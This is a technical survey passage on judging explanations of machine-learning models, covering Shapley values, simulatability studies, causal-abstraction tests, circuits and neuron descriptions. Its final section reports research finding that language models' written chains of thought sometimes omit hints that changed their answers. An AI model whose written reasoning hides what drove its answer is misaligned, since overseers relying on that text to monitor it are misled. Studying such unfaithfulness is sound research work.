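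*Explainability is Not a Game* also examines every non-constant model with four yes-or-no features. In more than 99 percent of these models, some irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value for at least one input, which mostly confirms that the definitions differ. More troubling, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in over 55 percent of the models. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes similar failures in continuous models, so the problem isn't limited to models that predict classes.

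One reply is that the two methods answer different questions. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and responds that decisive features can get a Shapley value of zero while useless ones get the largest value. But this response relies on the logical definition of "decisive" and "useless", and the dispute is about whether to use that definition. The Shapley calculation is correct by its own definition. The student's field affects the average because knowing that it is sciences rules out the arts students with 4 or 7 activities.

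The critics make a stronger case about how people read the scores. They cite earlier work which states that any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. Mathematically, "no influence" means that the feature never changes the average, whatever else is known. A college administrator would more naturally take it to mean that this student's field made no difference to this student's prediction, and on that reading the score of −0.50 is misleading.

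The Shapley values also depend on the reference student if the calculation replaces unknown features with that student's, as the bank's procedure does with its reference profile. Compared with a humanities student outside the honors program from a non-urban household, the honors student's Shapley values are 1 for honors and 0 for the other two features, which agrees with the logical analysis. Compared with an arts student who is also outside the honors program and from a non-urban household, they are −1.5, 1 and −2.5, and the value for field of study is again the largest in size.

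Létoffé and colleagues propose a repair that keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the average output with the sufficiency test. A set of features gets a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Honors status then gets a score of 1 in both trees, and the other features get 0. For the input (1, 1, 1) in the model with three yes-or-no features, the scores are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second feature gets the highest score because it is in both minimal reasons. Irrelevant features always get zero, and renumbering the classes has no effect. The new scores agree with sufficient reasons because they are built from them, so they are an improvement only for someone who wanted to know about sufficiency.

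Huang and Marques-Silva argue that any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features can be hard to compute, because it would identify the relevant features, a problem that is NP-complete even for some models whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) makes a similar argument about scores for the facts behind a database answer.

For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues therefore test sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. A feature with a rare value can then pass the test just because no other input in the sample shares that value. They report "essentially no correlation" between the resulting feature rankings and those from the SHAP software, but this overstates their results. On a measure where 1 means identical top features, average agreement was 0.84 for a small dataset of flower measurements and about 0.7 for another simple dataset, but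 close to zero for handwritten digits.

Some disagreement with SHAP may come from the software's approximations. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's feature rankings with exact Shapley values on 3,200 inputs from six small datasets, and only 3.5 percent of the rankings put every pair of features in the right order.

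## Explanations judged by whether a reader can predict the model

A sufficient reason can be provably correct and still give a reader very little information, as when the explanation for a handwritten digit kept 452 of the image's 784 pixels. Other researchers define the quality of an explanation as how much it helps someone predict what the model will do with new inputs, which they call simulatability. Lipton used the word for models that a person can work through by hand, but here the person only has to predict the output.

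Two of the tasks Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested for lay subjects test whether a person can predict the model. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output from the input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person says what would have to change to alter the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made counterfactual simulation easier to run by changing the input themselves and asking people to predict the new output.

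### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

An explanation can pass the forward test just by revealing the model's output. LIME's explanations can include the predicted probability, so a user can read the answer from it. An explanation can also encode the answer, as the single selected pixel did for handwritten digits. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler code, which highlights the first word of a text for one output and the second word for the other.

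Hase and Bansal use four controls:

- They explain some inputs and test people on others. (In the counterfactual test, the explanation is for the original input and the question is about the altered one.)
- They measure how well people predict the model after seeing the same examples without explanations.
- They include equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs. If a model is right 93.5 percent of the time, someone who knows the right answers can predict it 93.5 percent of the time without learning anything about it. On a balanced set, that strategy scores 50 percent.
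- They require an answer for every input, so that an explanation that covers only a few easy cases gains no advantage.

### What people learn from explanations

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions of two neural networks' outputs from undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw explanations from five methods: LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule under which the model usually makes the same prediction; a prototype method, which shows the most similar known case; a method that shows a series of edits that would reverse the prediction; and a combination of the other four.

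The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they had the explanations. The first two columns of numbers and the last two divide the same answers in different ways. Bold marks statistically significant changes.

| Method | Reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
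| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Edits | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Combination | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Two significant results out of 20 is not many, since chance alone would produce about one. But the margins of error are around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Their ratings did not predict whether they would get the next question right, so asking people to rate explanations is a poor substitute for testing whether the explanations help them predict the model.

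A sufficient reason for one prediction may not help a reader predict the model's output when the input changes. Anchor explained one positive prediction with the single word "bittersweet". The altered review said "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and readers could not use it to tell that the prediction would become negative.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that Hase and Bansal's students always saw the unexplained examples first, so practice alone could have improved their scores. They used different people for each condition and analysed 723 of their 1,150 participants after screening. Each person studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for seven new images without any explanations, and repeated this twice more. Utility is the accuracy of people who trained with explanations divided by the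 accuracy of people who trained without them, combined over the three rounds:

| Explainer | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
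| Heat map made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, which a heat map shows well. In the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84 percent of the model's outputs, against 63 percent for people without explanations. No explanation method helped people predict the model's outputs for the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map can show that the ears matter but not what about them matters. They also found that explanation methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this idea. Their suggestion is plausible, though they had only three datasets.

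They also compared utility with a deletion metric and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. Some of the least useful explainers were among the best on deletion. A good deletion score is therefore no evidence that an explanation will help anyone. The metric could still measure faithfulness accurately, because people may fail to understand a faithful heat map.

### Teaching a second model

Studies with people are slow, so Pruthi and colleagues replaced the person with a second model, the student, which learns to imitate the first model, the teacher. The score of an explainer is

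A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without them)

where A is the share of new inputs on which student and teacher agree. The student sees explanations only during training, so a code for the answer is no use to it in the test. One way to use the explanations is to penalize the student when its attention strays from the highlighted words. Another is to make it predict which words the explanation highlights.

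Without further restrictions, the best explanation under this metric would be a complete list of the teacher's weights, which the student could copy. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allow only forms that people can read, here the top 10 percent of the words, and try students with different designs. These are the rates of agreement for one student that learned through its attention:

| Explanation | 1,000 training reviews | 2,000 training reviews |
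|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Code for the output | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| Teacher's attention | 93.9% | 95.2% |

LIME's explanations do not help the student predict the model, although LIME ranked first on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the same paper. Attention explanations did well both with this student, which learns through attention and so seems to give them an advantage, and with a student that has no attention mechanism.

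For the student without attention, trained on 4,000 reviews, the code raised agreement from 71.1 to 77.4 percent, although Pruthi and colleagues say that it never beats having no explanation. Random words raised agreement to 75.8 percent, and the paper doesn't mark either gain as statistically significant. A small gain on this test needs a comparison with random words as well as with no explanation.

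They also tested 30 human students, who studied 40 reviews with explanations and then predicted the model's output on 20 reviews without them. Accuracy was 68 percent with LIME, 69 percent with attention and 75 percent with random words. The differences were not significant, but nothing suggests that the ranking from software students holds for people.

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, turned this test into a definition by training an explainer to be a good teacher. Their method solves one optimization problem inside another:

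Inner: θ*(φ) = the θ that minimizes the average of L_sim(S_θ, T) + β × L_expl(E_S, E_φ) over the training inputs

Outer: φ* = the φ that minimizes the average of L_sim(S_θ*(φ), T) over new inputs

T is the teacher, S_θ is a student with parameters θ, and E_φ is the teacher's explainer with parameters φ. L_sim measures how much the student and teacher disagree, and L_expl measures how much the student's explanations, E_S, differ from the teacher's. The inner problem is to train a student on a given explainer's output, and the outer problem is to find the explainer whose student performs best after the explanations are removed.

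Solving this exactly would require training a new student for every candidate explainer, so Fernandes and colleagues alternate between one small update to the student and one to the explainer. The explainer simply combines the attention heads of a transformer, the type of network they explain. Each head weights the words in its own way, and φ determines how much each head counts.

| Task and number of training examples | No explanations | Best of five standard explainers | Trained explainer |
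|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 500 | 81.7% | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| Film reviews, 2,000 | 84.8% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Photographs, 2,250 | 81.2% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| Photographs, 9,000 | 85.2% | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| Translation quality, 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 | 0.816 |
| Translation quality, 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.856 |

The last two rows show correlations between the student's and teacher's scores for translations. The gain is large for a few hundred film reviews and small almost everywhere else. A plain gradient method does better in the last row, which can happen because the search is approximate and covers only mixtures of attention heads.

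Hiding the explanations during the test matters even more when a program optimizes for a high test score. Fernandes and colleagues mention an earlier explainer that was trained for a student who could see explanations in the test. It sometimes learned to highlight punctuation as a code for the label. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead kept the explanations visible and penalized those that leaked the answer. Pruthi and colleagues object that this score could still be high if all the explanations but one did so.

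Even without leaks, a student can improve for reasons that have little to do with its particular teacher. For example, an explainer that always pointed to emotional words would help a student imitate almost any competent classifier of film reviews.

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, put people into the optimization, though they used it to choose a model instead of an explanation. They look for the model M that maximizes p(X|M) × p(M), where the first factor is high if M is accurate on the data X. The second is proportional to the average, over inputs, of

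maximum allowed time − average time people take to predict M's output

or zero if people take longer than the maximum. Lage and colleagues first train many accurate models, which requires no people. They then time people on a few of these, estimate the times for the rest with Gaussian process regression, and use the estimates to decide which model to test next. Their results suggested that different simple measures, such as the number of features or the length of a decision path, suit different datasets.

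This formula gives higher scores to faster predictions, whether or not they are correct. For a neural network, people see a simple local model fitted around each input. If the network's output doesn't change near an input, there is nothing to fit, and the input gets the maximum score without anyone looking at it. The accuracy requirement does at least exclude a network that gives the same answer for every input.

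### Explanations in words, and language models as readers

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, and people apply those explanations to other cases. Suppose a model says that a potted tomato needs water every day because plants in pots dry out quickly. A reader would expect the same advice about potted basil, so if the model recommends watering the basil once a week, the explanation has misled the reader. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines an explanation's precision as the share of such expectations that match the model's answers. It also measures generality, the variety of cases an explanation covers, because an explanation that applies only to the original question is hard to test. Explanations from the language models it tested had low precision, and the more plausible ones were not more precise.

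A precise explanation may add nothing to what the reader would have guessed without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore has people and language models predict a model's answers with and without explanations.

Such tests are easier to run with a language model in place of the human reader. *ConSim* (2025) gives a language model a description of the task and examples of the tested model's outputs with explanations, then has it predict the tested model's outputs on new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended these experiments and found that the language model often does the task itself and largely ignores the explanations.

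Given only the task description and class names, the reader scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Half of the model outputs in the test were correct, so a reader that always gave the right label would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, the reader must have matched at least 40 percent of the tested model's mistakes without having seen that model's behaviour. Adding explanations changed little. For one set of biographies, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with "scholarship" and "professor". Both methods scored 0.712. Explanations helped most on a harder task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance.

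*ConSim* remedies this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1", but Poché and colleagues show that this brings back the leak. They wrote a dummy explanation that only names the predicted class, for example by pairing "Class 1" with the concept "surgeon", and it beat every real method. Readers learn from it what the label stands for but nothing about how the model decides. Poché and colleagues recommend that every test of this kind include such a dummy, more of the tested model's errors, and several different readers.

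Their reader models had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might use explanations better. Even so, that wouldn't make them good stand-ins for people, who may find different things hard. Researchers still use models in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a reader with the same architecture as the tested model. It also gives the reader explanations with the test inputs, which could leak the answers, a problem Pruthi and colleagues tried to prevent.

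### Better predictions and better decisions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model that is easier to predict also leads to better decisions, since people rarely want to predict a model for its own sake. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Each participant saw a model with either two or eight features, with or without its weights. All versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation varied.

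People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its estimates more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed that model's estimates. Following the model more closely could have made their estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate, since the model was more accurate on those apartments than the people adjusting its estimates.

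The model badly overestimated the price of an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where everyone wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who were warned about the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment.

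*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for such results. People can learn from an explanation what a model will predict, but they need their own knowledge of the task to recognize when the prediction is wrong. Here they had to know that few buyers want a home with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

Zhou and Shah propose judging explanations by their "demonstrable utility". Having an explanation, or a new one instead of an old one, should make a measurable difference to a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation, auditing a model for fairness or making a decision. They add that recent findings cast doubt on all three uses. Among other studies, they cite a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people with an AI assistant did better than either alone, but explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people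 more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct. The evidence for spurious correlations is a little more favorable, since heat maps helped participants in Colin and colleagues' study predict the behavior of a model that relied on snow.

Zhou and Shah say that measuring utility would avoid the problem of solvable metrics. Utility is harder to optimize because every trial needs people, but Lage and colleagues have already optimized a score that comes from people, so the choice of measure still matters. If a test counts only correct decisions and the model is more accurate than its users, an explanation can score well by persuading them to accept every recommendation.

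## Explanations of a network's internal mechanism

Someone can predict a network's outputs correctly and still be wrong about how the network produces them. For example, one program might add three numbers from left to right and another from right to left, and their answers would be the same. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, therefore define an explanation as a short algorithm that the network implements, and they test an explanation by changing the network's internal state during a run.

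In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues proposed a test of this kind. They based it on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal system accurately simplifies a complicated one.

### Copying a state from one run into another

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, as in the introductory example in Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*. The proposed algorithm computes s = a + b and then returns s + c. Anyone who offers it as an explanation also has to specify which part of the network holds s, such as a particular group of neurons (the network's internal units, each of which holds one number). The test then has four steps:

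1. Run the network on a source input, say 4, 5 and 9, and record the state of the chosen neurons.
2. Run it on a base input, say 1, 2 and 3, but replace the state of those neurons with the recorded one.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm. In the source run s is 9, so the base run now returns 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Check whether the network also returns 12.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The network's answer depends on what the chosen neurons really hold:

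| What the neurons hold | Network's answer after the copy |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The complete sum | 18 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |

A network that always adds correctly could give any of these five answers, so the test can separate algorithms that have identical outputs.

The test follows from the definition. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call an algorithm H an abstraction of a network L if

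τ(L_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention I←i, which sets part I of the network to the value i. The mapping τ translates the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's. Changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. A single mismatch is a counterexample.

Large networks almost never pass perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that computes "p and q" correctly for all four combinations of true and false, yet has an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25 percent. There are 16 pairs of base and source inputs and two variables to copy, which makes 32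 interventions, and six of them give the wrong output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats the same score as a measure of how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

### Searching for the mapping

A low score may only mean that the researcher looked for s in the wrong place. Networks often spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables, in which case no group of neurons holds only s.

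Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with another small network for "p and q", which has two neurons. Its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains a mixture of p and q. If the base input is "false, true" and the source is "true, true", copying p should change the output to true, but copying the first neuron leaves it false. If the researcher first rotates the pair of neurons back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly p, and copying it gives the right output. Over all 32 interventions, accuracy is 93.75 percent for the neurons and 100 percent for the rotated coordinates.

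Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. It keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts only the rotation, using gradient descent to make the network's output match the algorithm's after a copy as often as possible. The accuracy score, previously used to test a mapping, is now used to search for one, and the mapping with the best score becomes the explanation. Zhou and Shah turned deletion metrics from a test into a method in the same way.

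Geiger and colleagues tried the search on a network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two are equal to each other if and only if the last two are. An algorithm that computes the two equalities separately reached 100 percent, compared with 60 percent for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. An algorithm that stores the first object and leaves all the work to the last step never got above 55 percent, where guessing gives 50. (They measured these scores on the same data that they used to find the rotations.)

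Their second experiment shows why a perfect score needs further checking. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They then searched the network and found a part that matched the variable "the first word implies the second" with 100 percent accuracy. With a further search, they split that part into two pieces, one for each word, with accuracy of up to 98 percent. The part apparently stored the two words but did not yet represent the relation between them.

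### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the mapping to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
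- Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

By the second assumption, a state identifies the input that produced it. A complicated enough mapping can therefore look up the value of any variable in the algorithm, and after a copy it can choose a state that leads to the required output. For the network that adds three numbers, one mapping would give a perfect score to the algorithm that starts with a + b, and another would give a perfect score to the one that starts with b + c. (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already shown that several algorithms can match one network.)

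The theorem shows only that such mappings exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them as small reversible networks. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible enough mapping, accuracy was 100 percent even for untrained models with random weights. On the task with four objects, a random network reached more than 80 percent.

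A random network can't do either task, so the mapping must have learned them itself. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Rotations worked better on the sentences, where they came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model.

Two other results make the problem less serious. Accuracy for the algorithm that stores the first of the four objects stayed near 50 percent even with the flexible mappings, possibly because the mappings were still too small. Accuracy was also low when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, because the mapping had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the network.

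Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but reply that it concerns implementation. They consider any mapping that passes the test enough for implementation, because it lets a researcher control the network's output. A good explanation, they argue, should also predict what happens with new inputs. For example, if a child solves the four-object task for shapes and faces by judging each pair and then comparing the two judgments, the child should also manage with arrows. A contrived mapping that fits only the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect success with arrows.

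So the mapping has to be limited, but they give no general rule for how and expect the right limits to differ between kinds of system and task. (They also write that reversible networks failed to learn the mappings that the theorem guarantees, but this is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object.) *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) takes the strictest approach and fixes the mapping in advance, so no mapping is learned.

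The reply seems right, and testing on new kinds of input is a precaution that takes little effort. But it doesn't solve a problem that Sutter and colleagues had pointed out. A researcher who allows only rotations assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions, but how it stores them is part of what the researcher wanted to find out.

### Pathways that the test creates

Rotations can also produce false matches. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that only copies its input. Given a number x, its three neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron has no effect on the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries the number. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying has these effects:

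| What the test copies | Neurons after the copy | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row passes the test as well as the third neuron does. The first neuron differs by 4 between the two runs, and copying along the halfway direction splits that difference equally between the first and second neurons. The second neuron goes from 0 to 2, a value it never has in a normal run, and the output rises by 4. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies such internal states, which are abnormal in the way that an input text with half its words missing is.

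Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small, on a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. A typical sentence introduces Mary and John, and after John hands something over, the model should name Mary as the recipient. They copied states between sentences with the two names in opposite order, which should make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". The middle column shows how much copying reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. A value above 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

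| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| One whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer, found by alignment search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the running total to which all layers add | 140.7% | 74.8% |

They call the second row an interpretability illusion because most of the effect disappears without a component that, much like the first neuron in the small network, normally has no influence on the output. They accept the direction in the last row as genuine because it keeps nearly all its effect under the same check.

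Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the check to the third neuron of the small network, which does carry the number. After they remove the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, copying along the rest gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject a correct explanation. Their calculation uses the shortened direction, though. Restoring it to full length, as Makelov and colleagues do, gives 5 for both the third neuron and the false direction, so the check accepts both. With either length, the check cannot distinguish the correct explanation from the false one in this network.

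Wu and colleagues also regard 4.2 percent as a plain failure to find anything. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied a version of alignment search to the language model Alpaca and reached around 85 percent accuracy, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

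Wu and colleagues make a good point about the check, but the first two rows of the GPT-2 table are hard to dismiss. Copying one direction within the layer pushes the model towards the wrong name, but copying the whole layer does not. Other parts of the layer must therefore cancel that direction's effect in normal use, so an explanation of the model's normal behaviour shouldn't attribute that behaviour to the direction.

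In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give examples that don't depend on parts the network ignores. In one, they searched a Pythia model for a variable that makes the verb singular or plural depending on the subject's gender, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English works like that, but the search found a match by combining a direction that separates men from women with an unrelated direction that controls the verb.

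Their second example is the plausible hypothesis that a model carries when it adds, as people do. To add 27 and 64, people carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, but 18 plus 11 needs no carry. If a model stores the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Using rotations, they found no carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99 percent of such sums right. They did find one with a slightly more flexible mapping, which can also stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions.

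They then moved the model's state within those two dimensions and recorded the answers. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, but moving along it didn't change the answer. Moving along a second direction, at right angles to it, raised or lowered the answer by 10. For a variable that the model does use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the direction that separated the two cases was nearly the same as the one that changed the answer. Deleting both dimensions of the supposed carry lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model hardly needs them to add, though networks can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

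A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for a carry in four-digit sums, but the copies worked in only 1.6 percent of new problems for one version of a model and 12.5 percent for another. Both versions may still store a carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

### Circuits

Another kind of explanation names the parts of a network that do a task, without necessarily stating the algorithm. Such a set of components and connections is called a circuit. It resembles a rationale, except that it selects pieces of the network instead of words. In their study of how GPT-2 Small handles the sentences about Mary and John, on which Makelov and colleagues build, Wang and others judged a circuit by three criteria:

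- It is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole network when everything else is disabled.
- It is complete if the two still perform alike after someone removes any of the circuit's components from both.
- It is minimal if every component matters, at least once some of the others are gone.

The last two criteria deal with redundancy, the problem that "great" and "superb" caused for occlusion. Suppose components A and B can each do a task alone and C contributes nothing:

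| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and C | Yes | Yes | No |

The first circuit is incomplete because removing A stops the circuit from working but not the network, which still has B. In the second circuit, removing A has an effect only after B is removed, so A counts as necessary. Checking completeness exactly requires testing every subset of the circuit. A circuit with 30 components has about a billion subsets, so researchers can test only some of them.

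The results also depend on how one disables a component. Suppose a component outputs 5 for every input and later layers rely on that value. Setting it to zero breaks the network, which suggests that the component belongs in the circuit. Replacing its output with the average, or with its output for another input, changes nothing, which suggests that it doesn't. Using the average can also give later layers a value that never occurs in a normal run. For example, a component that outputs either 1 or −1 may have an average of 0. The choice of method can therefore change which circuit is best, just as the choice of replacement pixels affects deletion tests on images.

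*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), sets common tests for these methods across four tasks and five models. Its part on circuits uses the area under a curve of faithfulness at different circuit sizes as the score, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark. Zhou and Shah's version of comprehensiveness similarly averages over every number of removed words. Some of the best methods for finding circuits give every component an adjustable weight and tune the weights to preserve the network's performance with as few components as possible. This is close to optimizing the benchmark's own score, which risks making the score a less reliable measure of circuit quality (Goodhart's law).

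The other part of the benchmark uses interchange interventions to score how well methods locate a variable. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search did best, as expected for a method that trains on such interventions. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's state into many simple features without being told which variable to look for, did no better than single neurons. In the competition, methods that used non-linear functions during training improved substantially on earlier results. This may be real progress, but given the experiments with random networks, researchers need to check that a more flexible method with a higher score hasn't learned the task itself.

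### Descriptions of single neurons

The smallest explanations of this kind describe one neuron in words, for example "active when the picture contains a dog". In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen and colleagues bring 19 methods of judging such descriptions into one framework with 18 metrics. They propose two sanity checks for these metrics. The missing labels test makes a description too narrow by removing some of the inputs it covers, and the extra labels test makes it too broad by adding inputs. A good metric should give a clearly lower score in both cases.

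An invented example shows how metrics can fail. A neuron has an activity of 1 for 100 dog pictures out of 1,000 pictures and 0 for the rest. A narrow description covers only 50 of the dogs, and a broad one covers all 100 dogs and 100 other animals:

| Metric | Correct | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of active pictures that fit the description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision: share of fitting pictures that are active | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
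| Difference in average activity between fitting pictures and the rest | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| AUC: chance that a fitting picture is more active than another, with ties counting half | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| F1: harmonic mean of recall and precision | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Recall cannot detect that the broad description is too broad. If recall defined a good description, "anything at all" would perfectly describe every neuron. The difference in activity and the AUC barely change with the narrow description, because the 50 missing dogs are few compared with the 900 inactive pictures. With a million pictures instead of 1,000, the difference in activity would be 0.99995. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* lists all three among the commonly used metrics that fail its checks. F1 falls with both descriptions in this example.

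The choice of test pictures can make a sound metric misleading too. To save work, researchers often test a description on the most active inputs plus a random sample of others, but Oikarinen and colleagues find that this also fails their checks. In the example, a test on the 100 active pictures and 100 random others would include only about 11 of the extra animals, so the broad description's precision would be 90 percent instead of 50 percent.

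Every metric in the table compares a description with the neuron's activity, but none measures how that activity affects the network's output. The first neuron in Makelov and colleagues' small network always equals the input, so "holds the input" describes it perfectly, but removing the neuron would not change the network's output.

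## The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. This text can be part of the computation, because the model produces each word from the words before it. It also reads like an explanation of the answer, but the model may have arrived at the answer first and then written a plausible justification, or relied on something that never appears in the text.

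*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides tests of faithful reasoning into contextual tests, which change the question or the chain of thought, and parametric tests, which change the model's weights.

### Hints, edits and erased knowledge

One contextual test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model then switches to C, the hint presumably affected its answer, so faithful reasoning should mention it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of new papers, describes a version of this test from Google DeepMind. The models' reasoning was unfaithful in 14 to 19 percent of cases with simple hints, but in none of the cases with hints that took several steps to work out. A hint of the second kind might give the number of the right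 option as the remainder when 91 is divided by 4. The researchers argue that on hard enough tasks the model needs the written steps to reach the answer. The difficulty required depends on the model, since a stronger one may work out the same hint without writing anything down.

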